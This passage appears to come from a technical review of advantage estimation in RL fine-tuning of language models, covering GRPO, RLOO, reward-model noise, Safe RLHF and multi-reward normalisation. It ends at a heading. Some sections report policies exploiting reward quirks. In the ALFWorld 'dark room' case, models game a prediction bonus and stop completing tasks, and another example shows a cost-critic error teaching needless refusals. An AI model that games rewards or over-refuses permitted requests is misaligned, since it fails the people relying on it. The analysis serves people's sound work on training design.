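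The threshold also changes the expected update less than the signs of the advantages suggest. A fixed threshold is a valid baseline, so if the group mean always stayed below it, the expected update would have the same direction as GRPO's, though single batches would differ. When all four advantages are negative, the update shifts probability from the sampled responses to ones the policy didn't try, which may encourage exploration. If the group mean is sometimes above the threshold and sometimes below it, a response's own score affects which baseline applies, which can add some bias.

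Garg and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rate pairs of solutions to coding or mathematics problems. They report that CoRPO generalised better than GRPO from coding to mathematics and from mathematics to coding.

CoRPO would be harder to apply with a learned reward model, because the model's scores have no fixed zero point. A threshold of 10.5 would work for the frozen process question, but on a prompt where every response scores near −2, it would give even the best response an advantage of about −12.5. The expected direction of the update would still be right, but the update would be far noisier than with the group mean.

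### Rewards that depend on the other responses

The proof that RLOO is unbiased assumes that a response doesn't affect the rewards of the others in its group. Developers sometimes break this assumption on purpose. For example, they may add a bonus for responses that differ from the rest of the group, to keep the policy from giving everyone the same answer.

Suppose a user asks for a name for a cat, the policy samples two good names that score 0.8 each, and the reward adds 1 to each score if the names differ. Both names then score 1.8 if they differ and 0.8 if they are identical. The two scores are equal in either case, so both advantages are zero, and GRPO can't learn anything from the bonus with groups of two.

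Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, derive the general rule. If the aim is to raise the group's average reward, a response should receive credit for its own reward plus the full change it causes in the others' rewards. Subtracting the group mean instead gives that change a weight of $-1/(G-1)$. A response that raises the others' rewards also raises the baseline, and so loses credit for helping them. For a bonus based on pairwise differences, GRPO retains this fraction of the correct weight:

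$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

The fraction is 0 with two responses, 1/3 with four and 3/7 with eight, and it never reaches 1/2. For a simple bonus like the one for cat names, developers can compensate by multiplying it by 3 with four responses or by 7/3 with eight, but no multiplier helps with two. Gao and colleagues also prove that no multiplier gives the right update in general if the reward multiplies each response's quality by its difference from the others.

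The error has a large effect when developers want the policy to reproduce a spread of opinions. Suppose 60% of people choose one answer to a survey question and 40% choose the other, and the reward penalises a response for matching others in its group. By Gao and colleagues' formula, GRPO converges to these shares:

| Responses per question | Share of the majority answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 80% |
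| 8 | 73% |
| Very many | 70% |

The paper proposes Team-GRPO, which removes the error by crediting each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. It converges to the correct 60% for any group size.

One experiment compared GRPO and Team-GRPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from many countries, using a 9-billion-parameter model and two responses per question. GRPO raised the squared error relative to the human answers from 0.20 before training to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. On NoveltyBench, a test of variety in open-ended answers, GRPO reduced diversity in every run and Team-GRPO preserved it.

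Team-GRPO is the wrong choice when a judge model ranks the responses within a group and each response's reward is its win rate. Win rates within a group always average one half, so no policy can raise the group's average reward, and Team-GRPO's expected update is zero. Subtracting the group mean still moves the policy towards responses that win.

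## How rescaling the advantage magnifies reward-model errors

Standard GRPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards, which scales up advantages the most in groups whose scores differ least. With 0/1 rewards, this only changes how much each prompt counts. A learned reward model's scores contain errors, and when the responses to a prompt are about equally good, their scores may differ only because of those errors.

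### Quality plus noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the score of response $i$ as its true quality $f_i$ plus noise $\varepsilon_i$ with variance $\tau^2$. GRPO's advantage is then roughly

$$\hat A_i \approx \frac{(f_i-\bar f)+(\varepsilon_i-\bar\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(f)+\tau^2}}$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales quality and noise by the same factor, so their ratio within the group doesn't change. But it gives every group's advantages a variance of 1, whether the differences in reward come from quality or noise.

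Suppose the policy samples eight equally good refusals of a dangerous request, and noise gives four of them a score of 10.0 and the other four 10.1. On another prompt, four responses score 9 and four score 11, and this gap reflects a real difference in quality. The standard deviations are 0.05 and 1, so dividing by them gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both groups. Without this division, the advantages would be ±0.05 for the refusals and ±1 for the other prompt.

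The division also discards what the reward model learned about how strongly labelers prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses means that labelers would choose the higher-scoring one about 52% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. After the division, both gaps move the policy equally strongly.

"Noise" is a slightly misleading word here, because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. Errors with no pattern would cancel over many responses and only slow down learning, but a consistent error changes what the policy learns. If "I can't help with that" always scores 0.1 more than "I won't help with that", the policy learns to prefer the first wording, and the division makes the training signal for that preference twenty times stronger.

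The drift penalty gives less protection in such a group. GRPO divides the scores by 0.05 but not the penalty, which weakens the penalty relative to the scores as much as cutting $\beta$ to a twentieth of its value would.

### Training without the division

Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight responses per prompt and a learned reward model. They compared GRPO with and without the division for three rewards: the quality score alone, the quality score multiplied by a measure of how much a response's wording differed from the rest of its group, and the quality score multiplied by a similar measure for meaning. GPT-4o judged the trained models' responses against those of a reference model. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length, and the Arena-Hard figures cover creative writing.

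| Reward | AlpacaEval, with division | AlpacaEval, without | Arena-Hard, with division | Arena-Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the division improved five of the six win rates, and the one decline was well within the margin of error. It also made the models' answers more varied with all three rewards. Li and colleagues conclude that the division helps when score differences are reliable but hurts when the scores are noisy and close together.

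They found no such effect in mathematics, where a program scored each answer 1 or 0. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 23.4% on four competition benchmarks with the division and 23.5% without it. They attribute this to the absence of noise in these rewards, which means all the variance comes from real differences.

Another possible reason is that 0/1 rewards limit how much the scaling factor can vary. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one response is correct and 0.5 if four are. Dividing by it multiplies the advantages in any group with both correct and incorrect responses by between 2 and 3, which hardly changes the balance between prompts. The mathematics result would probably look much the same even if the checker made occasional mistakes. The spread of a learned model's scores has no such limits, and in the refusal example the factor differs twentyfold.

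The ablation supports the explanation only indirectly, because it doesn't measure the noise in the reward model's scores. Removing the division also changes the average size of the advantages, and therefore the balance between the scores and the drift penalty, which could account for some of the improvement.

### One extreme score

The division has the opposite effect on a single very large error. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) point out that the reward model's training loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of a preferred and a rejected response widens, so nothing caps the scores. (Disagreement between labelers does limit the gap. If they choose one kind of response over another three times out of four, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1.) They argue that one extreme score can shift the group's mean enough to reverse the signs of the other responses'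 advantages.

Suppose a model gives four responses to the question about the frozen process, two refusals and two answers. The reward model should give the second refusal 10.2, but an odd phrase in it raises the score to 20.

| Response | Correct score | GRPO advantage | Score with the error | GRPO advantage with the error | Advantage from ranks with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First refusal | 10 | −1.18 | 10 | −0.76 | −1.34 |
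| Second refusal | 10.2 | −0.78 | 20 | +1.72 | +1.34 |
| First answer | 11 | +0.78 | 11 | −0.51 | −0.45 |
| Second answer | 11.2 | +1.18 | 11.2 | −0.46 | +0.45 |

With the error, both answers have negative advantages, and their mean advantage exceeds that of the first refusal by only 0.27, down from 2.16. The pairwise form of the update shows that subtracting the group mean adds no bias to the policy gradient, although Niu and colleagues say that the shifted mean does. The update still favors each answer over the first refusal, in proportion to the gap in their scores. The damage comes from the comparison with the second refusal, which is wrong because the reward is wrong.

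Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the damage from a large error. In a group of $G$ responses, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for a group of four, however high the score. Without the division, the second refusal would have an advantage of 6.95. The division therefore magnifies small errors and shrinks large ones. Which effect matters more depends on the kind of error a reward model tends to make.

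### Rewards based on rank

Niu and colleagues propose replacing scores with ranks. The best of $G$ responses receives 1, the worst 0, and the others evenly spaced values in between:

$$R_i=\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G-1}$$

The last column of the table shows the GRPO advantages for these rewards. The second refusal still has the highest advantage, because ranking doesn't correct the order. But a score of 20 now gives no higher an advantage than a score of 11.3 would, and the second answer's advantage is positive again.

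Ranking doesn't solve the problem of near-ties. Eight refusals with scores between 10.0 and 10.1 would receive the same rewards, from 0 to 1, as eight responses with scores between 9 and 11. Niu and colleagues prove that the variance of the rank rewards can't exceed 0.25, which rules out extreme values. But the variance would also need to shrink when the responses are nearly equal, and it doesn't. In a group of eight without ties, their variance is always 0.107, however close the scores were.

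In the writing experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO, and a critic model graded its writing out of 100. Converting one reward model's scores to ranks raised the average grade from 72.9 to 73.6, and doing the same with a second reward model's scores raised it from 73.1 to 74.7. Training with a reward model that had learned to rank several responses side by side produced an average of 81.3. That larger gain can't be attributed to ranks themselves, because it came from a different reward model with its own training data.

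A test on mathematics problems suggests that a random order can be harmless, at least with safeguards. Niu and colleagues ranked every correct response above every wrong one but ordered the responses within each class at random. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 37.5%, compared with 36.3% for ordinary GRPO and 38.0% with the ranking reward model. Their method also nearly eliminates the penalty for a correct response and the credit for a wrong one. When every response in a group is correct, a random order can then reinforce some of them but hardly penalise the rest, which may explain why accuracy rose.

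### Credit for lucky guesses

A program that checks only the final answer makes a different kind of error, because it gives a lucky guess the same reward as sound reasoning. If $n^+$ responses in a group are correct and $n^-$ are wrong, GRPO's advantages are

$$\hat A^+=\sqrt{n^-/n^+},\qquad \hat A^-=-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$$

In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, the only correct response among 16 has an advantage $\hat A^+$ of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. The paper calls the part of the advantage that comes from guessing "spurious" and argues that it trains the policy to guess.

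If reasoning succeeds more often than guessing, though, guesses have a negative advantage on average, because the penalties for unlucky guesses outweigh the credit for lucky ones. A policy that always guesses among four options would also average about four correct responses in a group of 16. It would produce exactly one in only 5% of groups, so an advantage of 3.9 would be unusual. The spurious credit is mostly noise, and the division makes it largest when success is rare.

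The paper's remedy, SignBalance, gives each correct response an advantage of +1 and each wrong one $-n^+/n^-$. In a group with one correct response out of 16, the correct one gets +1 and each wrong one gets −0.07. Only the correct responses have advantages whose size is independent of how many responses were correct, though the paper describes all the advantages this way. If 15 are correct, the one wrong response gets −15, compared with −3.9 under GRPO. SignBalance multiplies GRPO's advantages for the whole group by $\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$, so it gives less weight to prompts that the policy usually gets wrong and more to those it usually gets right. It doesn't separate guesses from reasoning.

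The experiments trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with 16 responses to each. These are some of the results:

| Method | Average of eight benchmarks | SAT-Math (multiple choice) | MATH-500 (open answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.2% | 65.6% | 56.6% |
| Dr. GRPO (no division) | 34.2% | 68.8% | 55.6% |
| DAPO | 36.3% | 71.9% | 55.4% |
| SignBalance | 36.6% | 71.9% | 53.6% |

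With the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 43.8% and GRPO 42.8%. The gains are mostly on multiple-choice tests, as the paper predicts, but they are weak evidence for its explanation. SAT-Math seems to have had 64 questions, since every reported score is a multiple of 1/64, and the model trained with SignBalance answered only four more correctly than the one trained with GRPO. The paper also reports each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its average on these same benchmarks.

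The training problems also offered little scope for guessing. By the paper's estimates, a random guess would succeed on only about 1.5% of them, even though more than half had short numerical or categorical answers. If the division were the main cause of harm from guessing, Dr. GRPO should have clearly outperformed GRPO, but their averages are the same.

### A small reward that takes over

A reward term can dominate the advantage even if it is much smaller than the main reward. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Success earned 10 points and failure 0. At each step the model also predicted what it would observe next, and a program checked the prediction. The model received 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. These changes largely cancel when added up,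 so predictions could alter the total reward for a task by at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

Early in training, all the attempts in a group often fail. Write $s_i$ for the total change in prediction accuracy during attempt $i$ and $c$ for the coefficient of 0.1. Leaving aside a small penalty for invalid actions, the attempts differ only in $c\,s_i$, and the coefficient cancels:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{c\,s_i-c\,\bar s}{c\,\text{std}(s)}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\text{std}(s)}$$

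Making the bonus smaller doesn't help, unless it becomes smaller than the other differences within the group. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three runs the largest advantages were between about 7 and 9, and the success rate fell to 1% or less. (Groups had only four attempts, but the program pooled the rewards of up to 200 separate steps before dividing, so a single advantage could reach about 14.)

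The models learned to stay where nothing unexpected happened. Their predictions became perfect, but they used all 50 permitted steps and stopped completing tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises wouldn't sit in a dark room.

Wang then removed only the division. The table shows how many of 140 test tasks a 4-billion-parameter model completed:

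| Advantage | No prediction reward | With prediction reward |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by the standard deviation | 42.9% | 0.7% |
| Group mean subtracted only | 57.9% | 52.9% |

Discarding the groups in which every attempt failed, while keeping the division, also prevented the collapse, and the model completed 40.7% of the tasks. The prediction reward was accurate, and the total reward still favoured success a hundred to one. The advantage caused the collapse by giving differences of less than 0.1 in one group as much weight as differences of 10 in another.

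Another run replaced the prediction reward with random values of the same variance, which the model couldn't influence. In validation during training, success was 23.4%, about 26 points below the run with no extra reward, but performance didn't collapse. This fits the distinction between random errors in a reward model, which slow learning when magnified, and consistent errors, which the policy can learn to exploit. Most of these results come from single runs, and all use rewards that a program can check. A learned reward model seldom gives several responses exactly the same score, so a small extra term would dominate the advantages only in groups where it varies more than the scores do.

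### Scaling over the whole batch

Developers can keep the size of the advantages stable without dividing each group by its own standard deviation. They can subtract each group's mean, as before, and then divide every advantage in the batch by one standard deviation calculated over all the groups. For a batch made up of the eight equally good refusals and the eight responses that really differ by 2, the advantages are:

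| Scaling | Equally good refusals | Responses that differ by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±0.05 | ±1 |
| Within each group | ±1 | ±1 |
| Over the batch | ±0.07 | ±1.41 |

Batch-wide scaling preserves the twentyfold difference between the groups. It works like a learning rate that adjusts to the typical spread of the scores. This protects against noise only while some prompts in the batch have responses that really differ in quality. If the responses to every prompt are about equally good late in training, the batch's standard deviation is also mostly noise, and dividing by it magnifies the noise again.

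Wang tested the prediction reward with REINFORCE++, which scales advantages over the whole batch. The model completed 48.4% of the validation tasks, compared with 55.2% without the prediction reward, and training didn't collapse. Training did collapse with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that forms its groups differently but still scales within them. Wang ran each setup once, so the seven-point gap under REINFORCE++ could be due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for a collapse to almost zero.

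Batch-wide scaling removes the protection against extreme scores. Suppose the group with the mistaken score of 20 is in a batch of 256 responses, and the advantages in the other groups have a standard deviation of 0.71 before scaling. The second refusal then gets an advantage of about 8.0, compared with 1.72 when scaled within its own group. The mistaken score also raises the batch's standard deviation to 0.86, which shrinks the advantages on every other prompt by about 18%.

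## Combining a helpfulness score with a safety score

Developers who want a model to be both helpful and safe often score the two qualities separately, then combine the scores into one advantage. They can add the scores and compute the advantage of the total, or compute an advantage for each score and add the advantages. Both methods give the same result with exact critics and no rescaling, but the results differ when a critic is wrong or when training divides by a standard deviation.

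### Two models, two critics and a multiplier

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), labelers compared responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and marked each response as safe or unsafe. They agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harm comparisons train a cost model, $C$, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. For a pair in which $y_h$ is more harmful than $y_l$, the cost model's loss is

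$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The last two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. The cost therefore has a meaningful zero point, which a reward model's score lacks.

Training maximises the average reward on the condition that the average cost stays at or below a threshold. Dai and colleagues set the threshold to 0 in their first round of training and to −3 in the next two. A multiplier $\mu$ sets the weight of the cost. (The paper calls it λ, but it has nothing to do with GAE's λ.) After each step the program updates it by

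$$\ln\mu \leftarrow \ln\mu+\alpha\,\mu\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is the average cost minus the threshold and $\alpha$ is a step size. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, $\mu$ is 1 and the average cost is 2 above the threshold, $\mu$ rises by about 2%. It falls when the average cost is below the threshold.

PPO trains one critic to predict the reward and another to predict the cost. GAE turns their predictions into two advantages, and the policy learns from

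$$\hat A_t=\frac{\hat A_t^{R}-\mu\,\hat A_t^{C}}{1+\mu}$$

A single critic could predict $R-\mu C$ instead, but its target would change every time $\mu$ did. Separate critics avoid this.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds, adding new attack prompts before the second and third. The share of responses that labelers marked as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human ratings of helpfulness also rose. They compared this method with training on $R-\nu C$ for seven fixed weights $\nu$ between 0.01 and 100, and GPT-4 judged all seven to be worse. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final value of $\mu$ would lead to the same policy. Either none of the seven was close enough to that value, or the changing weight and separate critics made the policy easier to train.

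### How the multiplier scales a critic's error

When λ is below 1, a critic that misjudges later text adds a false advantage to the token that leads there. If the reward critic adds $b_R$ and the cost critic adds $b_C$, the error in the combined advantage is

$$\frac{b_R-\mu\,b_C}{1+\mu}$$

Relative to the helpfulness advantage, the cost critic's error therefore counts $\mu$ times.

For the question about the frozen process, the answer scores 11 for helpfulness and the refusal scores 10. Suppose the cost model correctly gives both the same low cost, but the word "kill" causes the cost critic to overestimate the cost by 1 in each of the 20 states after "Run". At λ = 0.95, this error gives "Run" a false cost advantage of 0.64. The table shows how far the combined advantage of "Run" exceeds that of "Sorry".

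| μ | Exact cost critic | Cost critic with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 0.17 | −0.37 |

Once $\mu$ exceeds about 1.6, the policy learns to refuse, even though the reward model and the cost model are both right. All prompts share the same $\mu$, so harmful responses to other prompts can raise it until a previously tolerable cost critic error on this prompt teaches the policy to refuse. At λ = 1, the cost critic's errors would add only noise, but $\mu$ would scale that noise too.

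### Safety compensation

Even with exact critics, Safe RLHF can leave some responses harmful. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example with two prompts, where the response to one has a cost of −10 and the response to the other has a cost of 5. The average cost of −2.5 satisfies a threshold of 0, although the second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

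The fault lies in the constraint, not in the advantage estimate. The constraint required only that responses be safe on average, and training achieved that. Dai and colleagues started from the stricter requirement that every response be safe, but replaced it with the average because reinforcement learning couldn't easily enforce the stricter version.

Peng and colleagues instead penalise the average of $\max(C,0)$, so a very safe response counts as 0 and can't offset a harmful one. They tested both penalties on a model that gave unsafe responses nearly half the time even though its average cost was already below the threshold. Training on the average cost made the model no safer, but their penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses.

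RePO uses only the helpfulness advantage for safe responses and the combined advantage for unsafe ones. This may introduce another error in the advantage. Suppose the cost critic predicts the ordinary cost, as the published algorithm suggests, and its prediction for a dangerous request is 4. A response with a cost of 2 is unsafe, but its cost advantage is −2, so the cost term makes it more likely. A refusal with a cost of −5 would have a cost advantage of −9 in Safe RLHF and receive much more credit, but in RePO it receives none for being safe. Subtracting the critic's prediction only from the costs of unsafe responses breaks the rule that a baseline can't depend on the action.

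Other researchers have changed the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and aims to provide a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method that constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average.

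### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the adjustable multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$J_R-\mu\max(J_C,0)$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward and $\mu$ stays fixed. While the average cost is above the threshold, the policy learns from both scores. Once it falls below, the cost has no effect.

Pandit and colleagues state a theorem that the best policy under this objective exceeds the threshold by at most $\epsilon$ if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\mu\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$. This lower bound on $\mu$ is too small by a factor of two, because exceeding the threshold can raise the average reward by as much as $2R_{\max}$, and the penalty has to outweigh that gain. With rewards between −10 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, $\mu$ would have to be at least 200. The researchers' experiments use a moderate fixed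 $\mu$ that doesn't depend on $R_{\max}$, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The penalty applies to the average cost, so it doesn't prevent safety compensation by itself. The cost model limits the problem because its scores lie between 0 and 1. No response can score −10, and if the average cost is kept to a threshold of 0.1, at most a fifth of responses can have a cost of 0.5 or more.

Pandit and colleagues also found errors in Safe RLHF's cost model. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says that it takes a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's model gave this harmless response a cost of 0.80, above its boundary of zero, while the new cost model gave it 0.05. A more accurate critic would only reproduce this error, because the error is in the score itself.

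Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the comparisons. Five safe responses form ten pairs, and they argue that the pressure to rank these pairs outweighs the five safety labels and pushes the cost of the least safe response above zero. But Dai and colleagues' loss includes both labels in every pair, so each label counts four times. When the least safe response has a cost of zero, its labels push that cost down harder than the comparisons push it up. Sensitivity to keywords, which Pandit and colleagues also report, is a better explanation for the lock example. Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF's responses in about 60% of comparisons, but CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the penalty, so this result doesn't show what the fixed penalty contributes.

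### Summed scores and separate advantages in RED

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, provide early evidence on both ways of combining learned reward and cost models. One version trains on the summed score $\frac12(R-C)$, and the other uses Safe RLHF's two advantages and multiplier. They ran each version with the whole score at the last token and again with the score spread over the response. To spread a score, they give each token the change it makes to the reward model's output:

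$$\tilde r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{\le t-1})$$

They do the same with the cost model. The table gives the share of responses that the cost model rated safe, which was 45.1% for LLaMA before reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Method | Score at the last token | Score spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | PPO, summed score | 50.3% | 54.9% |
| LLaMA 7B | PPO, multiplier | 67.2% | 67.3% |
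| LLaMA 7B | RLOO, summed score | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| LLaMA3 8B | PPO, summed score | 58.2% | 65.3% |
| LLaMA3 8B | PPO, multiplier | 51.6% | 57.3% |

The multiplier gave safer responses than the sum with LLaMA but not with LLaMA3. The LLaMA3 result may be because the constraint does little to make a policy safer once its average cost reaches the threshold. With the whole score at the last token, the average cost under the multiplier was 0.03, close to Safe RLHF's first threshold of 0. That policy also scored higher for helpfulness than the policy trained on the sum.

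RLOO lowered the summed score it was supposed to raise. The score averaged 0.28 before training, 0.24 after RLOO and 0.11 after RLOO with the score spread over tokens, while PPO raised it to 0.50. Spreading the score increased both the average reward for helpfulness, from 1.33 to 2.27, and the average safety cost, from 0.85 to 2.05. Unless the drift penalty held RLOO back, a badly weighted objective doesn't fully explain these results, because RLOO failed to improve that objective.

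Spreading the score across the tokens should make no difference to standard RLOO. The token rewards add up to the response's score minus the reward model's output for the prompt alone. That output is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses. The drop from 44.2% to 37.0% must therefore come from how the program used the token rewards, or from chance.

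In PPO, spreading the score across the response changes the advantage just as adding the reward model's score for each prefix to the critic's prediction would. An exact critic would cancel the change. With an inexact critic, the result depends on how informative the prefix scores are. Nikulkov found that ordinary reward models ranked half-finished responses little better than chance, but the gains under PPO suggest that the prefix scores still helped here.

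The experiment can't show whether RLOO did badly because it lacks a critic. PPO and RLOO differ in their baselines, in clipping and in how they credit individual tokens, and Li and colleagues didn't run RLOO with a multiplier. The multiplier version of PPO also differs from the summed version in two ways, a changing weight and a second critic. The same cost model supplied the training signal and measured safety, so its errors could explain some of the differences. Li and colleagues also told GPT-4 to judge with harmlessness first, and it rated RLOO slightly better with the score spread over tokens, contrary to the cost model.

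A later experiment suggests that methods without a critic can learn both goals. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used GRPO with a judge model's estimated probability that a response was safe as the reward. Training a Llama model on this reward alone cut the success rate of harmful requests to 4% in one run and 15% in another, but every checkpoint lost to the starting model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Adding a helpfulness reward on harmless and general prompts raised the win rates to 59% and 53%, though a Qwen model still did worse than its starting model. Across both models, harmful requests succeeded no more often than before in three of four runs. This isn't a direct replication of RED, since the safety reward came from a judge model and the helpfulness reward applied only to some prompts.

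### One goal or both

GRPO adds another difficulty because it divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) describes a task with two rewards, each 0 or 1, and groups of two responses. In one group, the first response meets neither goal and the second meets one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the first response again meets neither goal but the second meets both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups, so meeting one goal counts as much as meeting both.

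Their remedy is to normalise each reward separately within the group and then add the results:

$$\hat A_i=w_1\frac{r_{1,i}-\bar r_1}{\text{std}(r_1)}+w_2\frac{r_{2,i}-\bar r_2}{\text{std}(r_2)}$$

With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, the advantages are −1 and +1 in the first group and −2 and +2 in the second. The paper's figures are smaller by a constant factor because it computes the standard deviation slightly differently. GDPO then scales the advantages over the whole batch, which keeps the difference between the groups.

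Simply removing the division would also separate the two groups, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools. A program scored the correctness of each call from −3 to 3 and its format as 0 or 1. These are averages over five runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
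| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The failure on format may have a simple cause. Without the division, which scales up small differences, the larger correctness reward dominates training.

GDPO also did better than GRPO on mathematics with a 4,000-token limit on responses. On AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 53.1% accuracy with 0.2% of its responses over the limit, compared with 50.2% and 2.1% under GRPO. Programs scored all of these tasks, so the results don't show how GDPO handles noisy scores from learned helpfulness and safety models.

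### What separate normalisation does to the weights

Liu and colleagues also count how many distinct advantages each method can produce, and take a higher count to mean a more precise signal. But if developers want the highest total, two responses with the same total should have the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that separate normalisation doesn't guarantee this. For example, a group might have one response that is helpful but unsafe, two that are safe but unhelpful, and one that is neither helpful nor safe. The first three each have a total of 1. Under GDPO, the helpful response gets an advantage of 0.73 and the two safe ones each get 0.42, because helpfulness is rarer than safety in this group.

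Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out the weights that result when training adds the scores before normalising them. A normalised score with an intended weight of $\mu_k$ gets an effective weight of

$$\mu_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that score in the group and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ that of the weighted sum. The score that varies more therefore has more influence. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports this effect with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on two rewards. With separate normalisation, accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas with addition first it peaked early and then declined.

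Girgis and colleagues also object that raising one multiplier changes $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ and so affects every other score. But $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ divides all the scores in a group equally, so they keep their intended proportions. It distorts the balance between prompts instead, because it makes some groups count more than others. Normalising each score separately removes this shared divisor but multiplies each raw score by $\mu_k/\sigma_k$, which changes the proportions within every group. Girgis and colleagues normalise separately, and they acknowledge that their method no longer follows the original objective exactly.

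This could be a problem for safety scores on harmless prompts. Suppose the policy gives two answers and two refusals to the question about a frozen process, and the safety model scores the refusals 0.05 higher.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 11 | 5.00 | +1 | 0 |
| Each refusal | 10 | 5.05 | −1 | 0 |

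A negligible 0.05 difference in safety cancels a full point of helpfulness, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If that difference is only an error in the safety model, normalising the two scores separately has magnified the error twentyfold. Scaling each score over the whole batch would largely avoid this.

Changing the reward weights doesn't always shift the balance as intended. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the length limit. They explain that the policy optimises the easier reward first. Normalising each reward separately may also contribute. If one response out of 16 is too long, its length advantage is −3.9. Halving the weight reduces this to −1.9, which is still larger in magnitude than the correctness advantages of ±1 when half the answers are right.

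Making one reward conditional on the other worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, and GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although 12.3% of responses then exceeded the length limit. A developer could give credit for helpfulness only when the cost model rates a response safe. Harmful answers would then earn nothing for detail, but harmless answers that the cost model wrongly rated unsafe would also lose their credit.

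## Refusals of harmful and harmless requests

When the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, GRPO learns from a harmful request only if the group contains both kinds. If the policy responds safely with probability $p$, all $G$ responses in a group are safe with probability $p^G$ and unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

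A group of eight responses is mixed 99% of the time at $p=0.5$, about 34% at $p=0.05$ and 8% at $p=0.01$. At $p=0.01$, a group of 64 would be mixed 47% of the time, but it would require sampling eight times as many responses.

Subtracting the mean removes any score that all the responses in a group share. The advantages are therefore zero whether the responses are all safe or all unsafe, even though the policy has far more to learn when they are all unsafe.

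Zero is almost the right advantage in both cases. If the policy responds safely 1% of the time, the value of the prompt is 0.01, and an exact baseline would give each unsafe response an advantage of −0.01. The main problem is that the policy hasn't produced a safe response to reinforce. This tie, called advantage collapse, slows learning but doesn't push the policy towards unsafe responses.

### GRPO on four reasoning models

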